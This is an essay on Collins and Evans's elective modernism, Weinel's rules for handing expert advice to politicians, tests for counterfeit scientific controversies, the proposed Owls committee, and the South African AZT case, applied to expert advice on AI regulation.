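# Elective modernism and the bodies that report expert opinion on AI

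## Elective modernism and the two phases of a decision

Governments that make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) depend on advice from people who know the technology better than ministers do. Their advice is usually a mixture. The same adviser may report how a model performed on a test, guess what models will be able to do in three years, and recommend that developers should need a licence. A minister then has to work out how much of this to accept because of the adviser's knowledge, and how much elected people should decide. This is harder when the experts disagree, and harder still when nobody in the ministry can tell whether they do. Several bodies now try to report what AI experts think, including the International AI Safety Report, a scientific panel of the United Nations, and various surveys and forecasting panels.

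Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science at Cardiff University, have worked on the general form of this problem since 2002. They argue that a democracy should choose to value science because of the values scientists try to live by, regardless of whether their results are true or useful. They call this position elective modernism. They also divide any public decision that involves science or technology into two phases. In the technical phase, experts address factual questions by scientific norms. In the political phase, citizens and their representatives decide what to do, with the technical advice as one input. Their cases come from vaccines, AIDS drugs and radioactive fallout on sheep farms, so applying the scheme to AI extends it to a subject they did not cover.

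### Three waves of science studies

The scheme grew out of an argument within science studies, the field in which sociologists, historians and philosophers examine how scientists work. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) described the field's history as three waves and apologized to those whose work they had caricatured.

The First Wave was at its height in the 1950s and 1960s. Social analysts assumed that science produced the best knowledge available and tried to explain how. The philosopher Karl Popper studied the logic of scientific discovery, while the sociologist Robert Merton studied the social norms of scientists, such as the norm that a claim should be judged regardless of who makes it. Advice on public questions came from the top down, because a good scientific training was thought to entitle people to speak with authority in their own field and often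 in other people's.

The Second Wave began in the early 1970s, after the historian Thomas Kuhn had suggested that logic alone does not explain why scientists change their minds. Sociologists, including Collins, observed scientific controversies and found that experiments did not settle them. Suppose two laboratories disagree about whether an effect exists. To know which of them ran the experiment properly, one has to know whether the effect exists, which is what the experiment was meant to show. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Controversies do end, but on the Second Wave account scientists need more than data and method to end them.

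Many people in the field drew the political conclusion that if expert advice rests on social assumptions, citizens should have a share in making it. The legal scholar Caudill (2020), in *Expertise in Political Contexts*, traces Collins's change of direction to this point. Collins had been a leading force in the Second Wave, but he balked at the step from "science is social" to "science should reflect what the citizenry wants". Collins tells it a little differently. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he says that his group was trying to show that science is a craft embedded in society, that a much larger postmodern movement with an antiscience flavour swamped this early work, and that he changed his emphasis with the 2002 paper.

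Collins and Evans credited the Second Wave with solving the Problem of Legitimacy by showing that people outside certified science can hold knowledge that matters to a technical decision, and that including them improves decisions. But nobody had said where the inclusion should stop, which Collins and Evans called the Problem of Extension. If the line around certified scientists is wrong and no other line replaces it, everyone's opinion on whether a reactor is safe counts the same.

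Collins and Evans propose the Third Wave as a way to draw a new line while keeping the Second Wave's findings. Second Wave sociologists asked how scientists reach a consensus. Collins and Evans ask how anyone should decide before a consensus exists, because political decisions usually cannot wait for one, or for hindsight to show who the real experts were. Collins had already been in this position in a controversy about AI, where he joined the dispute and argued from what he knew about knowledge instead of recording how it unfolded.

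### Being an expert and being right

If sociologists can no longer say that scientists have special access to the truth, they need another reason for governments to listen to scientists. The Third Wave starts by looking for that reason in expertise. Collins and Evans (2019), in *Populism and Science*, define experts as people who have been socialised into a community of practice and whose peers recognise that they have. People become experts the way they become native speakers, by spending a long time among those who already have the skill. Driving a car and doing theoretical physics are both forms of expertise, but they differ in how many people have access to them and how much status they carry.

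Philosophers have often linked expertise to being right. Collins and Evans deliberately define it by socialisation instead. Experts often disagree with one another, so many of them must turn out to have been wrong, and it would be odd to conclude that they had never been experts. Defining expertise by socialisation lets a government identify the people it should consult while the question is still open, which is the only time it needs to. However, the definition does not help it choose between two experts who contradict each other.

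The amount of socialisation needed depends on the job. Collins and Evans developed their categories by reflecting on their own fieldwork. A sociologist studying a field of physics begins with no expertise in it. After years of talking to the physicists, some sociologists can hold an interesting conversation about the work, follow the jokes and see what is at stake in a dispute, although they could not run the apparatus. Collins and Evans call this interactional expertise. A contributory expert can do the work and add to it. In later writing, Collins argues that interactional expertise is common. Most gravitational-wave physicists know most of what they know about their own field through its language, since each has hands-on experience of only a narrow part. The social role of someone who learns the language without ever contributing is rare, though.

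In a live controversy, the contributory experts who matter most are the core set, the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on the disputed point. The core set is often tiny, perhaps a dozen people or half a dozen groups. Collins and Evans observe that certainty tends to be greater just outside the core set than within it. Members of the core set constantly hear each other's counter-arguments and remain cautious for a long time. Scientists in neighbouring fields learn of the dispute from digests and conversation, which leave out the doubts, so they become certain sooner. A poll that reaches well beyond the core set may therefore show firmer agreement than its members would claim.

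Expertise does not depend on certificates, and the best illustration is the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of Cumbrian sheep farmers. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills where the farmers grazed their flocks, and government scientists came to advise on managing the sheep. The farmers knew how sheep behave on those hills and how rainwater moves across them, and they had lived beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant since soon after the Second World War. On some points they knew more than the scientists, who were reluctant to listen. Other writers had called the farmers "lay experts". Collins and Evans reject the phrase as a contradiction in terms and say the farmers were simply experts, with contributory expertise that nobody had certified.

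They also draw a practical lesson from the case. Two bodies of knowledge can be combined even if only one side learns to talk to the other, but that side is then responsible for combining them properly. Here it was the scientists' job to acquire interactional expertise in hill farming. If they were unwilling, the farmers could have used a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself, to put their case in terms the scientists would find harder to dismiss.

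By the same reasoning, Collins and Evans give scientists speaking outside their own specialism no more authority over a technical decision than other citizens. They allow one partial exception, which they call referred expertise. Someone who has done contributory work in one science knows what such work involves, and so can manage a project in a related science better than an outsider could. Applied to AI, the rule would mean that a prize-winning computer scientist who has never worked on the question at hand should count, on that question, for about as much as a thoughtful voter. Much existing advisory practice gives such scientists more weight.

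### Valuing science for its aspirations

Socialisation separates experts from everyone else, but it does not separate astronomers from astrologers, who also serve long apprenticeships and can tell good practitioners from bad. Collins and Evans acknowledged this problem in 2002 and said they had little to offer on it. Their best suggestion was that a relevant expertise should be continuous with that of the core set, as a sheep farmer's is with a radiation ecologist's and an astrologer's is not. They later gave a fuller answer, which they called elective modernism.

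Collins and Evans reply by pointing to what scientists aim at, rather than by arguing that astronomy works and astrology does not. The Second Wave persuaded them that claims about truth and success remain open to dispute for as long as a controversy lasts, and controversies last longer than governments can wait. Scientists aim to work out how a claim could be shown wrong, look for corroboration, ignore the personal attributes of whoever makes a claim, keep their own interests out of their work, and act honestly. Individual scientists regularly fall short of these aims. Collins and Evans call the aims formative aspirations because they define science, in that a person who abandoned them would no longer be doing it.

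Much of the list is Merton's, but Collins and Evans justify it differently. Merton defended the norms of science by their results, arguing that science flourished best in democracies and helped them win the Second World War. Collins and Evans hold, without appealing to results, that it is simply better to try to find out whether a claim is wrong than not to try, much as it is better to govern without arbitrary authority than with it. For anyone who wants more, they suggest imagining a society with the opposite aspirations, such as the one in Orwell's *1984*. They also argue that democracies have a reason to protect scientists who act on these aims, because such scientists help keep alive values that a democracy needs, including honesty and disinterestedness.

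They do not always keep to their refusal to predict outcomes. In the same paper they write that better decisions will follow if more weight goes to people who have tried to generate knowledge in the scientific way. Taken literally, that is a prediction about outcomes. They presumably mean "better" in the moral sense, since a page later they insist that the argument makes no claim about growth, jobs or technology. The slip is understandable, because most people who want a government to listen to scientists want it to make fewer mistakes.

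The aspirations also don't fully separate mainstream science from the fringe. Collins and Evans concede that fringe scientists are often real experts who share most of the norms, so they need an additional, sociological test to tell the two apart. They argue that people on the fringe value originality so far above loyalty to a shared body of theory that even their own specialist meetings have little coherence.

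In Collins and Evans's account, the technical and political phases each have their own values. People in the technical phase commit themselves to the formative aspirations of science, and people in the political phase commit themselves to democratic values, under which every citizen's preference counts and minorities keep their claims. Readers will probably take "technical" and "political" to mean a split between facts and values, as in some older models of advice, where experts supply facts that are treated as neutral and politicians add value judgements at the end. Collins and Evans cannot divide the phases this way, because their 2017 book accepts that the Second Wave destroyed the distinction between facts and values.

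An expert who has to decide whether a laboratory test of an AI model is evidence of how the model will behave in use must make a judgement that is not free of values. The judgement still belongs to the technical phase, because the expert is supposed to reach it by looking for ways it could be wrong and ignoring who would like which answer. The statistician Shalizi, in *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*, a review of the 2017 book, finds the position slippery. Collins and Evans still rely on a difference between describing what is and prescribing what ought to be, and he complains that they never explain what the discredited distinction was, if it was not that one. The complaint is fair, but the working rule is still usable, because one can ask which norms should govern a discussion without having a theory of facts.

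### The technical phase and the political phase

The 2002 paper outlines the division with an oval cut in half. The core set and the uncertified experts are above the line, and everyone's rights as citizens and stakeholders are below it. Scientists appear in both halves, above the line for what they know and below it because they vote like anybody else. Evans and Plows explained in 2007 what each half does. *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2010), by Martin Weinel, a doctoral student of Collins and Evans, gives the fullest version and sets out the steps.

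A decision begins in the political phase. Anyone may take part, and the participants decide what the issue is, which research deserves priority, and what standards the experts must meet. They also decide whether there is a technical question to ask. In Weinel's example, a country is deciding whether to build a nuclear power station. If everybody already agrees on small, decentralised energy sources, nobody needs to know whether the station would be safe, and the technical phase never starts.

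If factual questions arise, they go to the technical phase, in which only people with the relevant expertise take part, certified or not. Their task is just to answer the questions put to them, saying what is known, what is in dispute and what is possible. The matter then returns to the political phase, where the participants may decide, or may realize they asked the wrong question and send back a better one. Experts can help word the questions, since they are more likely to know which ones can be answered, but on Weinel's account they do not control the wording.

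For AI, the technical phase might cover whether a given model gives novices useful help in making a pathogen. The political phase would cover how much of that help a society will tolerate in exchange for the model's other uses, as well as the earlier decision to ask about pathogens instead of, say, unemployment.

The main rule Collins and Evans set for the technical phase is that nobody may argue for a result because it is desirable, which they call extrinsic politics. They do not claim that science is free of politics, which would contradict decades of Collins's own research. The historian Steven Shapin showed that brain scientists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh, arguing over phrenology (the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals character), saw features in the brain that matched their positions in local politics. This influence is intrinsic, because it comes with having human beings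 do the research, and nobody can remove it completely. Asking Edinburgh politicians what the structure of the brain ought to be would have been extrinsic. Collins and Evans compare this to how we treat judges. Researchers may discover that judges' social backgrounds affect their verdicts, but no one concludes from this that judges should take instructions from their friends.

An AI researcher who trained in one school of thought and finds its hypotheses more plausible than a rival's is showing intrinsic politics, and the remedy is to include people from the other school in the discussion. A researcher who urges colleagues to lower a risk estimate because the higher figure would frighten investors, or to raise it because the higher figure would bring regulation, has stepped outside the technical phase. This second case is clear only when someone states the motive aloud. A person who wants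 a particular answer can usually find a scientific-sounding reason for it, and when the motive stays hidden, the ban can be enforced only by other experts testing that reason.

Two scholars of science, Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne (who studied the sheep farmers), attacked the 2002 paper soon after it appeared. Wynne thought it marked a return to rule by experts. In his view the public's trouble with science has less to do with unrecognised experts than with institutions that decide for everybody what an issue is about. Jasanoff argued that experts often give irrelevant advice on misguided questions unless the public can contest how those questions are framed. Weinel answers that both critics overlooked the political phase, where framing is open to all, and that no fundamental disagreement remains. His reply is partly convincing, because it answers the charge that the scheme keeps citizens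 out. But by his own account the tasks of the two phases were not clearly described until 2007, so critics writing in 2003 are less at fault for the oversight than he suggests. A right to frame the question also does citizens little good if a ministry has written it before anyone else hears of it. Other critics say that the phases cannot be separated even in principle.

### Rules for the handover

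Most of the practical content of elective modernism concerns the moment when an answer passes from experts to politicians. Both sides have duties.

Honesty requires that advisers not claim more certainty than they have, and there is also a practical reason. Collins and Evans think that scientists have encouraged the public to expect a kind of magic from them, and that each failure turns people against science in general. They would prefer people to think of science as a craft, with the failures and uncertainties of any craft. They criticize the way scientists still present their results, citing the announcement that gravitational waves had been detected, by most standards a triumph.

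Politicians must not pass off their own choices as technical necessities. Collins and Evans give the example of economic policy, where governments often want to gamble on contested evidence. Governments may do so, but they should admit that an alternative exists and that the people who favour it are not cranks.

The political phase also has priority. Weinel quotes a principle from a 2010 paper he wrote with his supervisors, that "political judgments always trump scientific judgments". Experts only advise, and giving them more power would be technocracy. A legislature may still delegate some kinds of decision to experts, as many do with drug licensing, but delegating is itself a political decision, which the legislature can reverse.

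Weinel's minimal default position explains why it matters who the experts are even though politicians can always overrule them. Politicians may choose any policy they like, but they may not hide, distort or deny what the experts say. Expert advice therefore limits the reasons they can give in public for a policy.

In his example, the relevant experts, including farm workers, are fairly certain that a pesticide is safe. A government may still ban it and explain that it wants the country's farming to be purely organic. But it must not claim that the experts are unsure or that they found the pesticide dangerous.

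The case that prompted the rule had higher stakes. Between October 1998 and August 2000 the South African government refused to provide the antiretroviral drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, although the drug reduces the risk that a mother will pass the virus to her child. From October 1999 leading members of the government justified the refusal by saying that the drug's safety was a matter of scientific controversy. President Thabo Mbeki had found the alleged controversy by reading scientific literature on the internet. Under the minimal default position a government may decline to provide AZT even when experts unanimously call it safe, but it must defend that decision to the voters on other grounds and may not invent a dispute among the experts to justify it.

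An expert consensus limits the reasons politicians can give only if it is firm enough. Weinel requires the participants in the political phase to choose a scale of certainty and a cut-off point before the experts report, so that nobody can move the cut-off after seeing the answer. Above the cut-off, a politician's reasons must not contradict the experts. Below it, Weinel treats the experts as not knowing, and neither side may appeal to them. For example, if experts lean towards thinking genetically modified food is safe but are too unsure, a minister can't cite safety as a reason to allow it or danger as a reason to forbid it. Experts who cannot agree may hand in a split report, which has the same effect.

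The cut-off is the weakest part of the design, at least for a subject like AI, because it turns graded opinion into a yes or a no. Suppose most of the relevant experts think a serious accident is unlikely, but a sizeable minority do not. A minister could reasonably want to say so and use it to justify a precaution. On a strict reading of Weinel, she has nothing technical to say, because an uncertain answer should not support any policy. Collins and Evans (2019) are less strict, and let a government act on uncertain and contested evidence as long as it describes the evidence that way. Their version seems better because it keeps the ban on misrepresentation, which is what mattered in the South African case, and drops the idea that uncertain knowledge doesn't count as knowledge.

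Weinel places his minimal default position between two others, which differ on whether politicians may choose against a firm expert consensus and whether they may misdescribe it when they give their reasons. Under technocracy they may do neither. In the 1960s Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court" in which scientists would argue a disputed question before scientist-judges, and he took it as obvious that policy must then rest on the verdict. Under what Weinel calls technological populism, politicians may do both, because experts have the same standing as everyone else on every question and there is no separate expert advice to misdescribe. Under the minimal default position, politicians may choose against the consensus but may not misdescribe it. This is a modest constraint, since a politician willing to look for another reason can always find one, but it lets the public know that a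 choice was made and who made it.

### From the 2002 paper to the work on populism

The scheme's purpose changed as it grew. Its authors described the problem they addressed in 2002 as academic. They wanted a rationale for widening expertise that also showed where to stop. The reception was hostile, and Collins, Weinel and Evans later decided that this was partly their own fault, because they had not discussed any institutions that could stand between science and society and had left the paper's politics covert when it needed to be overt.

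Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) set out the programme's politics in *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*. They named technological populism as the main danger while still rejecting technocracy. They recommended that societies ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, and publicise the answers widely, before making the decision, which is always political. By this point elective modernism was at the centre of the programme.

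*Why Democracies Need Science* (2017), by Collins and Evans, defended elective modernism at book length and proposed the Owls, a committee of natural and social scientists that would tell politicians how far the relevant experts agree. Collins and Evans still worried about unlimited participation, but Vira Bushanska's review of the book reports that they also saw a threat to scientific values from a market ideology that judges science by its usefulness and from mass media that distort it for profit.

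Two years later, Collins and Evans turned to the threat of populism, which they define by how a government treats "the people". In a democracy, the people are many individuals with changing opinions, and each election counts them again. A populist government treats the view that won the last election as the permanent will of the whole nation and regards those who disagree as traitors. Independent experts are a nuisance to such a government because they can contradict it. The paper's main example is the claim that President Trump's inauguration in 2017 drew a larger crowd than Obama's. Experts on photographs said that it had not, and Trump's counsellor Kellyanne Conway offered what she called an "alternative fact". Collins and Evans think the claim was deliberately blatant, and that its aim was to move the right to interpret photographs from people who know about photographs to people who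 know the will of the nation.

Scientific advice therefore joins the free press, the courts and the opposition as a check on government, and the minimal default position becomes a rule of constitutional conduct. On this view, a government that lies about what experts think does damage even if its policy turns out well. The evidence is thin, because the paper relies on a few vivid examples and does not examine whether countries that respect their scientific advisers slide into populism less often. The argument still gives some reason to care about the handover rules, since a voter can object to being lied to without having any view on the science.

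### An aim, and an objection to it

Collins and Evans say that governments and scientists should try to keep the two phases apart, not that they succeed. In their 2017 book, in passages that Shalizi quotes, they return to the Edinburgh phrenologists and concede that local politics helped to decide the outcome. They write that the guiding principle should be to eliminate such effects "so far as possible". Separation is in this sense a formative aspiration like the others, and evidence that scientists fail at it is not an argument against trying.

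They accept the odd consequence that scientists must ignore what sociologists like Collins say about how consensus forms, because aiming at truth in the way science requires means believing that truth is there to find. Sociologists must do the same while doing sociology. In 2002 the authors called this compartmentalisation. Shalizi calls it "doublethink" and suggests that an analysis its own practitioners must forget in order to practise may simply contain a mistake.

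Bushanska, in *Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2017) Why Democracies Need Science*, raises a different objection, to how Collins and Evans defend the values of science. They call these values good "in a self-evident kind of way". They admit that they cannot prove the alternatives abhorrent, but say that a reader who does not find them so has something wrong with him, as would a person prepared to torture children for no reason. Bushanska objects that this prevents discussion, because it treats anyone who doubts the choice as defective. She also finds it inconsistent, because Collins and Evans accept that making knowledge helps to produce a society's norms and often reproduces its existing hierarchies. Common sense about the goodness of science would then be partly a product of science, and so weak evidence for it. She also thinks that the book has a political programme of its own, although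 it asks for politics and science to stay apart.

The first part of this seems right. An appeal to self-evidence persuades only those who already agree, and it is a strange choice for people whose list of virtues includes looking for ways their own claims might be wrong. Shalizi shows its weakness by making the same appeal for oracles, asking how anyone could prefer the views of those who disdain the gods to the views of the pious. The two appeals have the same form. Science differs from oracles in that organised investigation finds things out more often than reading entrails does, but Collins and Evans have ruled out using that reason. Shalizi adds that they never explain how they arrived at exactly this list of values.

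The rules for the handover do not depend on the appeal. A person who values scientific norms for the ordinary reason that checking a claim tends to expose mistakes can still accept the two phases, the ban on extrinsic politics and the minimal default position. But that person can't defend expert advice in fields where checking has not yet produced much, as Collins and Evans want to do. In their 2017 book, they argue that governments should go on consulting economic forecasters despite the forecasters' poor record, because the forecasters at least try in the right way. Shalizi replies that if reliable forecasts are not available, a government might look for policies that do not depend on them. Ministers who receive forecasts about AI have the same two options.

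## The Owls, a proposed committee to report how far scientists agree

The rule that politicians may overrule experts but not misrepresent their views works only if somebody can establish what the experts think. A president and his critics may both claim to be describing the science, and most members of a parliament cannot tell who is right. In their 2017 book, Collins and Evans propose a committee called the Owls to establish what the experts think.

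### What the committee would do

Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether hospitals should give a certain drug to pregnant women, and it hears that scientists disagree about the drug's safety. The ministry would ask the Owls what people with relevant expertise believe about its safety, and how widely and firmly they believe it, rather than whether the drug is safe. The Owls would work out who those people are, study how far they agree, and report what they agree on and how strongly. They would give the report to the politicians without recommending a policy, and the politicians would decide.

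Shalizi describes the Owls' task more narrowly, as telling governments whether there is a serious controversy on a subject. Ministers would probably ask that question most often, since "scientists disagree" is a convenient reason for doing nothing. But just a yes or no would leave out most of what Collins and Evans want politicians to learn.

As Bushanska describes the proposal, the Owls would be natural scientists who understand the social analysis of science, and social scientists who accept both the Second Wave's criticism of science and the elective modernist case for valuing it. She gives no proportions. Shalizi pictures mostly sociologists of science, with a few sociologically minded scientists.

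The Owls are named for the bird's ability to turn its head and look the opposite way, because a member has to see a dispute as the scientists in it do and then look at the scientists themselves. The name also plays on a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman, that philosophy of science is about as useful to scientists as ornithology is to birds, which Collins and Evans extended to other kinds of bird. According to *Do democracies need knOWLedge?* (2020), a review of the book that is critical of the Owls, they call working scientists eagles, scientific fundamentalists hawks, and philosophers who act as apologists for science vultures.

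Bushanska's summary gives no rule for appointing or removing members, which is a large gap for a body whose reports could embarrass a government.

### Why agreement needs studying

Collins and Evans think that asking leading scientists works badly for the ministry during a dispute, because scientists "believe in their work and champion it fiercely" (quoted from the book by Caudill). A good scientist doesn't drop an idea at the first objection, but a researcher who has spent ten years on a hypothesis is a poor judge of how many colleagues accept it. Asking scientists in neighbouring fields doesn't help much either, because they tend to be more certain than the core set.

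Collins and Evans therefore call the substance and strength of a consensus a social-scientific fact, not a natural-scientific one. For example, toxicologists study whether a drug harms infants, but whether they agree that it does is a fact about toxicologists. Establishing this requires knowing how they argue, whom they take seriously and how they abandon a claim.

Reading the journals is no substitute for that knowledge. In *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, Weinel (2008) retells a case from Collins's research on gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that physicists were trying to detect. In 1992 the physicist Joseph Weber was lobbying the United States Congress against funding LIGO, an observatory that would use lasers to look for the waves and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Weber argued that the bar-shaped detectors he had invented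 in the 1960s were already sensitive enough. He could cite a 1984 paper with calculations supporting this, and a 1989 paper in which his group and an Italian one reported that their bars had registered signals coinciding with a supernova. His opponents could answer with a refutation that Leonid Grischuk published in 1992.

Physicists in the field had rejected Weber's claims during the 1980s, but they did so by talking at conferences. They did not bother to publish the rejection because it made no practical difference until Weber went to Congress. A congressional aide who counted papers would therefore have concluded that the question was open, and perhaps that Weber was ahead. Grischuk's paper told his colleagues nothing new. Its real purpose, in Weinel's account, was to give LIGO's supporters something to show politicians. To find this out, the aide would have needed to know the physicists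 or somebody who did.

The same question has come up in American courts. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, judges have had to assess whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Edward Cheng, a law professor, would instead have jurors ask what the relevant scientific community believes and defer to it, and he thinks laypeople are perfectly able to find this out. Evans (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, welcomes the new question but doubts that laypeople can answer it. Judging between rival accounts of what experts believe takes some understanding of their communities and practices, which outsiders lack. Jurors would fall back on the everyday cues they use to spot a liar. Evans gives this as the reason for a separate institution such as the Owls.

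He also shows that the Owls' task would be harder than it looks, because the amount of agreement depends on how the claim is worded. Specialists who all accept that a chemical is correlated with a disease may disagree about whether it causes the disease. A useful report would have to give the level of agreement on each claim separately. A government that asked only about the strongest claim would hear that the experts were divided.

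Practical problems also rarely fall within one discipline. Fingerprint examiners hold that their method identifies people reliably, while a more critical group of academics holds that nobody has established this. The members of each group may firmly agree with one another, so what the Owls report depends on which group they treat as the relevant experts. People with long practical experience, like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, may also fairly object that the scientists' research leaves out some of the knowledge that matters.

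### Grades of consensus

Collins and Evans write that the First Wave recognised only scientific truth, whereas now there are "grades of consensus". The phrase suggests a scale, but Caudill, who quotes it, does not report one.

Evans later proposed a court hearing loosely modelled on the Owls. Before the trial, a judge would take evidence about what the relevant experts believe. If the judge found a strong consensus, the jury would have to treat the fact as established, and neither side could call witnesses against it. Evans's example is the uniqueness of DNA profiles, though a defendant could still argue that the laboratory had contaminated the sample. If the judge found a partial consensus, as with fingerprints, the judge would outline it to the jury and explain how far each expert community shared it. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill,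 Collins and Evans, 2024) adds that if the judge can discern no consensus, the existing rules apply and the jury hears the rival experts.

Evans expects the middle of these three grades, "partial", to be perhaps the most common result, but it could describe a field in which one group in twenty dissents or one that is evenly split. The report would be more useful to a minister if it stated how many research groups hold the minority view, whether the dissenters do the relevant work themselves, and whether their number is growing. If consensus is a social fact, these things can be found out, and the Owls would be the obvious people to do it.

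### Telling fringe science from mainstream science

Anyone measuring agreement among scientists must first decide whose opinions to include. Fringe scientists make this difficult because many of them are real experts, but Collins and Evans point out that science would cease to exist if scientists took every fringe claim seriously.

One of the criteria Collins and Evans offer, the incoherence of fringe science, rests on what Thomas Kuhn called the essential tension. Scientists have to work within the accepted theory of their field but also be ready to question it, and these demands conflict. Mainstream scientists accept the conflict, while fringe scientists resolve it by favouring originality. An observer could in principle apply the criterion by attending a fringe meeting and noting whether the speakers build on one another's results or each present a separate theory of everything. All of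 Collins and Evans's criteria concern how a group behaves, not whether its theories are true.

The AIDS dissidents, a small movement that influenced South African policy, fit the description. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, they may not agree among themselves about what causes AIDS. Most of them, however, seem to believe that HIV scientists are taking part, largely unknowingly, in a conspiracy to sell expensive drugs.

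The criterion would wrongly admit a small group that agreed closely on an eccentric theory. It could also exclude people who ought to count. In a young field, several schools may be working without a shared theory, and their meetings might look as incoherent as a fringe conference. Owls who applied the criterion mechanically would exclude them.

### Weinel's four tests for a counterfeit controversy

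Weinel approaches the same problem through disputes. A minister who hears that scientists disagree needs to know whether the relevant experts really do or whether someone has invented the dispute. Weinel calls an invented dispute a counterfeit scientific controversy. Tobacco companies were especially skilled at creating them, and he opens his paper with an industry executive's remark that "doubt is our product".

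He then imagines waking one morning convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer, perhaps because people inhale fibres from the skin. He issues a press release. Newspapers find lung-cancer patients who ate a lot of kiwis, worried citizens campaign for a ban, and cancer specialists deny the link. On television this would look like a scientific controversy. But if governments had to treat it as one, anybody could commit public money by thinking up a risk, and people can think up an unlimited number of risks. Weinel derives four tests from what the kiwi affair lacks. A dispute that fails any one of them is counterfeit for policy purposes.

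**Continuity with science.** The person making the claim must intend it to fit with existing science, changing that science only as much as the new finding requires. Revolutionary ideas can meet this condition. One claim that fails it is that HIV came from a plot by the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA. In September 2000 newspapers reported that South Africa's health minister had received a book chapter making this claim and had sent copies to every provincial health department.

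Whoever starts the dispute must have relevant expertise, either from working among experts on the subject or from long practice elsewhere. Weinel would count a lung-cancer researcher, or someone who knew many workers in the kiwi industry and had seen many of them die of the disease, but not himself.

**Supporting research.** Somebody must have done an experiment, developed a theory or made systematic observations that bear on the claim. The work need not appear in a journal, and the person who did it need not hold a degree. Weinel's example of failure is Andrew Wakefield, the British doctor who suggested at a press conference in 1998 that the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. Wakefield had enough expertise to pass the previous test, but his paper in *The Lancet* described only twelve children, and he and his co-authors wrote that they "did not prove an association"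 between the vaccine and the condition. Weinel judged that the claim failed this test before the journal retracted the paper in 2010, so the judgment did not depend on later findings about the study.

**Continuing disagreement among experts.** The relevant specialists must still be arguing about the claim. A claim fails this test if they have finished arguing about it or never thought it worth a reply. Weber fails because, although he was a published expert, his peers had stopped listening to him by 1992.

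Weinel acknowledges that a minister cannot use the tests to decide which side to believe in a genuine controversy. A counterfeit controversy may also concern a true claim, since somebody could one day find that kiwis do cause cancer. He limits the tests to policy, and he supported further research on Wakefield's hypothesis even while calling the public controversy counterfeit. All his examples are extreme and had ended when he wrote, so he could not show that the tests work on an ongoing dispute.

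Of the four requirements, continuing disagreement seems to matter most. Whether a controversy is genuine depends on whether the relevant experts are seriously arguing about the claim, not on whether an expert or an amateur first raised it. Unfortunately, this requirement is also the hardest to apply from outside, as Weber's case shows, and a minister would most need the Owls' help with it.

### The Mbeki government and AZT

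Weinel's most detailed case, which underlies the minimal default position, is the South African government's refusal to provide AZT to pregnant women with HIV. A clinical trial published in 1994 had shown that the drug cut transmission from mother to child by about half, and further trials confirmed that it worked. The American regulator licensed it for this use in 1994, and others followed, including South Africa's Medicines Control Council. Scientists had published work on AZT's toxic effects, but after what he calls intensive research, Weinel found only one peer-reviewed paper, published in November 1999, stating that its risks outweighed its benefits.

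In late 1998, with pilot sites about to open in every province, the government shelved the plan because of its cost and argued that education would be a better use of scarce money. On 28 October 1999, President Thabo Mbeki gave a different reason for refusing, telling the upper house of parliament that a large body of scientific literature alleged that AZT was dangerous. He had asked the health minister to find out "where the truth lies", and he urged members to read the literature for themselves on the internet.

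Weinel traced the sources of President Mbeki's information. Mbeki's interest began with a manuscript by Anthony Brink, a lawyer who described himself as a self-taught expert on AZT. Brink had assembled quotations from scientific papers about the drug's toxicity and added sarcastic commentary, and by his own account he did not try to mention its benefits. He argued against giving it to pregnant women, but none of the papers he used for this argument concluded that its risks outweighed its benefits. Mbeki also seems to have read websites run by the dissidents, whose hypotheses AIDS researchers had rejected long before and by then ignored. He met a few scientists at a South African medical university two or three months before the speech, but kept in touch only with those who thought the drug too toxic.

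Collins, Evans and Weinel use "primary source knowledge" for what a person can learn from scientific papers without talking to the people who write them. Databases contain worthless papers as well as important ones, and someone who only reads the papers cannot tell which is which. Weinel concludes that the controversy was counterfeit because Mbeki lacked the expertise to start it.

Weinel's conclusion is right, but his reason for it is doubtful. A president can accurately report that pharmacologists disagree without being a pharmacologist. If specialists had really been divided over AZT in 1999, Mbeki's ignorance would not have made the controversy counterfeit. It was counterfeit because the people whose doubts he repeated had lost the argument years before. On Weinel's own evidence, the controversy fails the test of continuing disagreement, and Mbeki's lack of expertise explains why he did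 not notice.

If the Owls had reported in 1999, they would presumably have said that specialists overwhelmingly accepted the drug for this use, while acknowledging its side effects, and that the published dissent came from people whose arguments specialists no longer responded to. Members of parliament, whom the president had told to consult the internet, could have read that report instead. The government could still have refused the drug because of its cost or to avoid depending on foreign drug companies, but voters could then have debated those reasons. Because the government presented the question as a scientific one under investigation, it never had to defend its choice.

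Weinel doubts that anything written in advance would have stopped Mbeki, and he is probably right. By his account, the dispute went on until 2003, when the courts forced the government to provide treatment. He estimates that a national programme from 1999 could have prevented about 105,000 infections in three years, by halving the 70,000 infections in babies each year. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the programme would have reached every infected mother from the start. In the body of his paper he gives a safer figure of tens of thousands.

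### Objections to the Owls

The review that lists the birds also collects objections to the committee, one of which is that a consensus can be wrong. Collins and Evans agree, which is partly why they would have the Owls report on what experts think instead of on nature. If the Owls report that most specialists think a drug is safe, the report is accurate as long as most of them do think so, even if the drug later proves harmful.

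This protects the Owls' accuracy, but it doesn't explain why a minister should care about the report. Caudill and colleagues go further in answering the lawyer Nathan Schachtman, who complained that Cheng's rule would reduce science to informal polling. They reply that a witness to the consensus must know the evidence in the field, and that anybody may challenge a finding of consensus, for example because it rests on suspect data. They add that undisputed facts would be a better guide than consensus, but that these aren't available in the cases that reach a court. This is a sound argument for using consensus when there is nothing better. It also means that an Owl report should include some account of why the experts agree, because fifty specialists who all rely on one flawed dataset provide little more support than one would.

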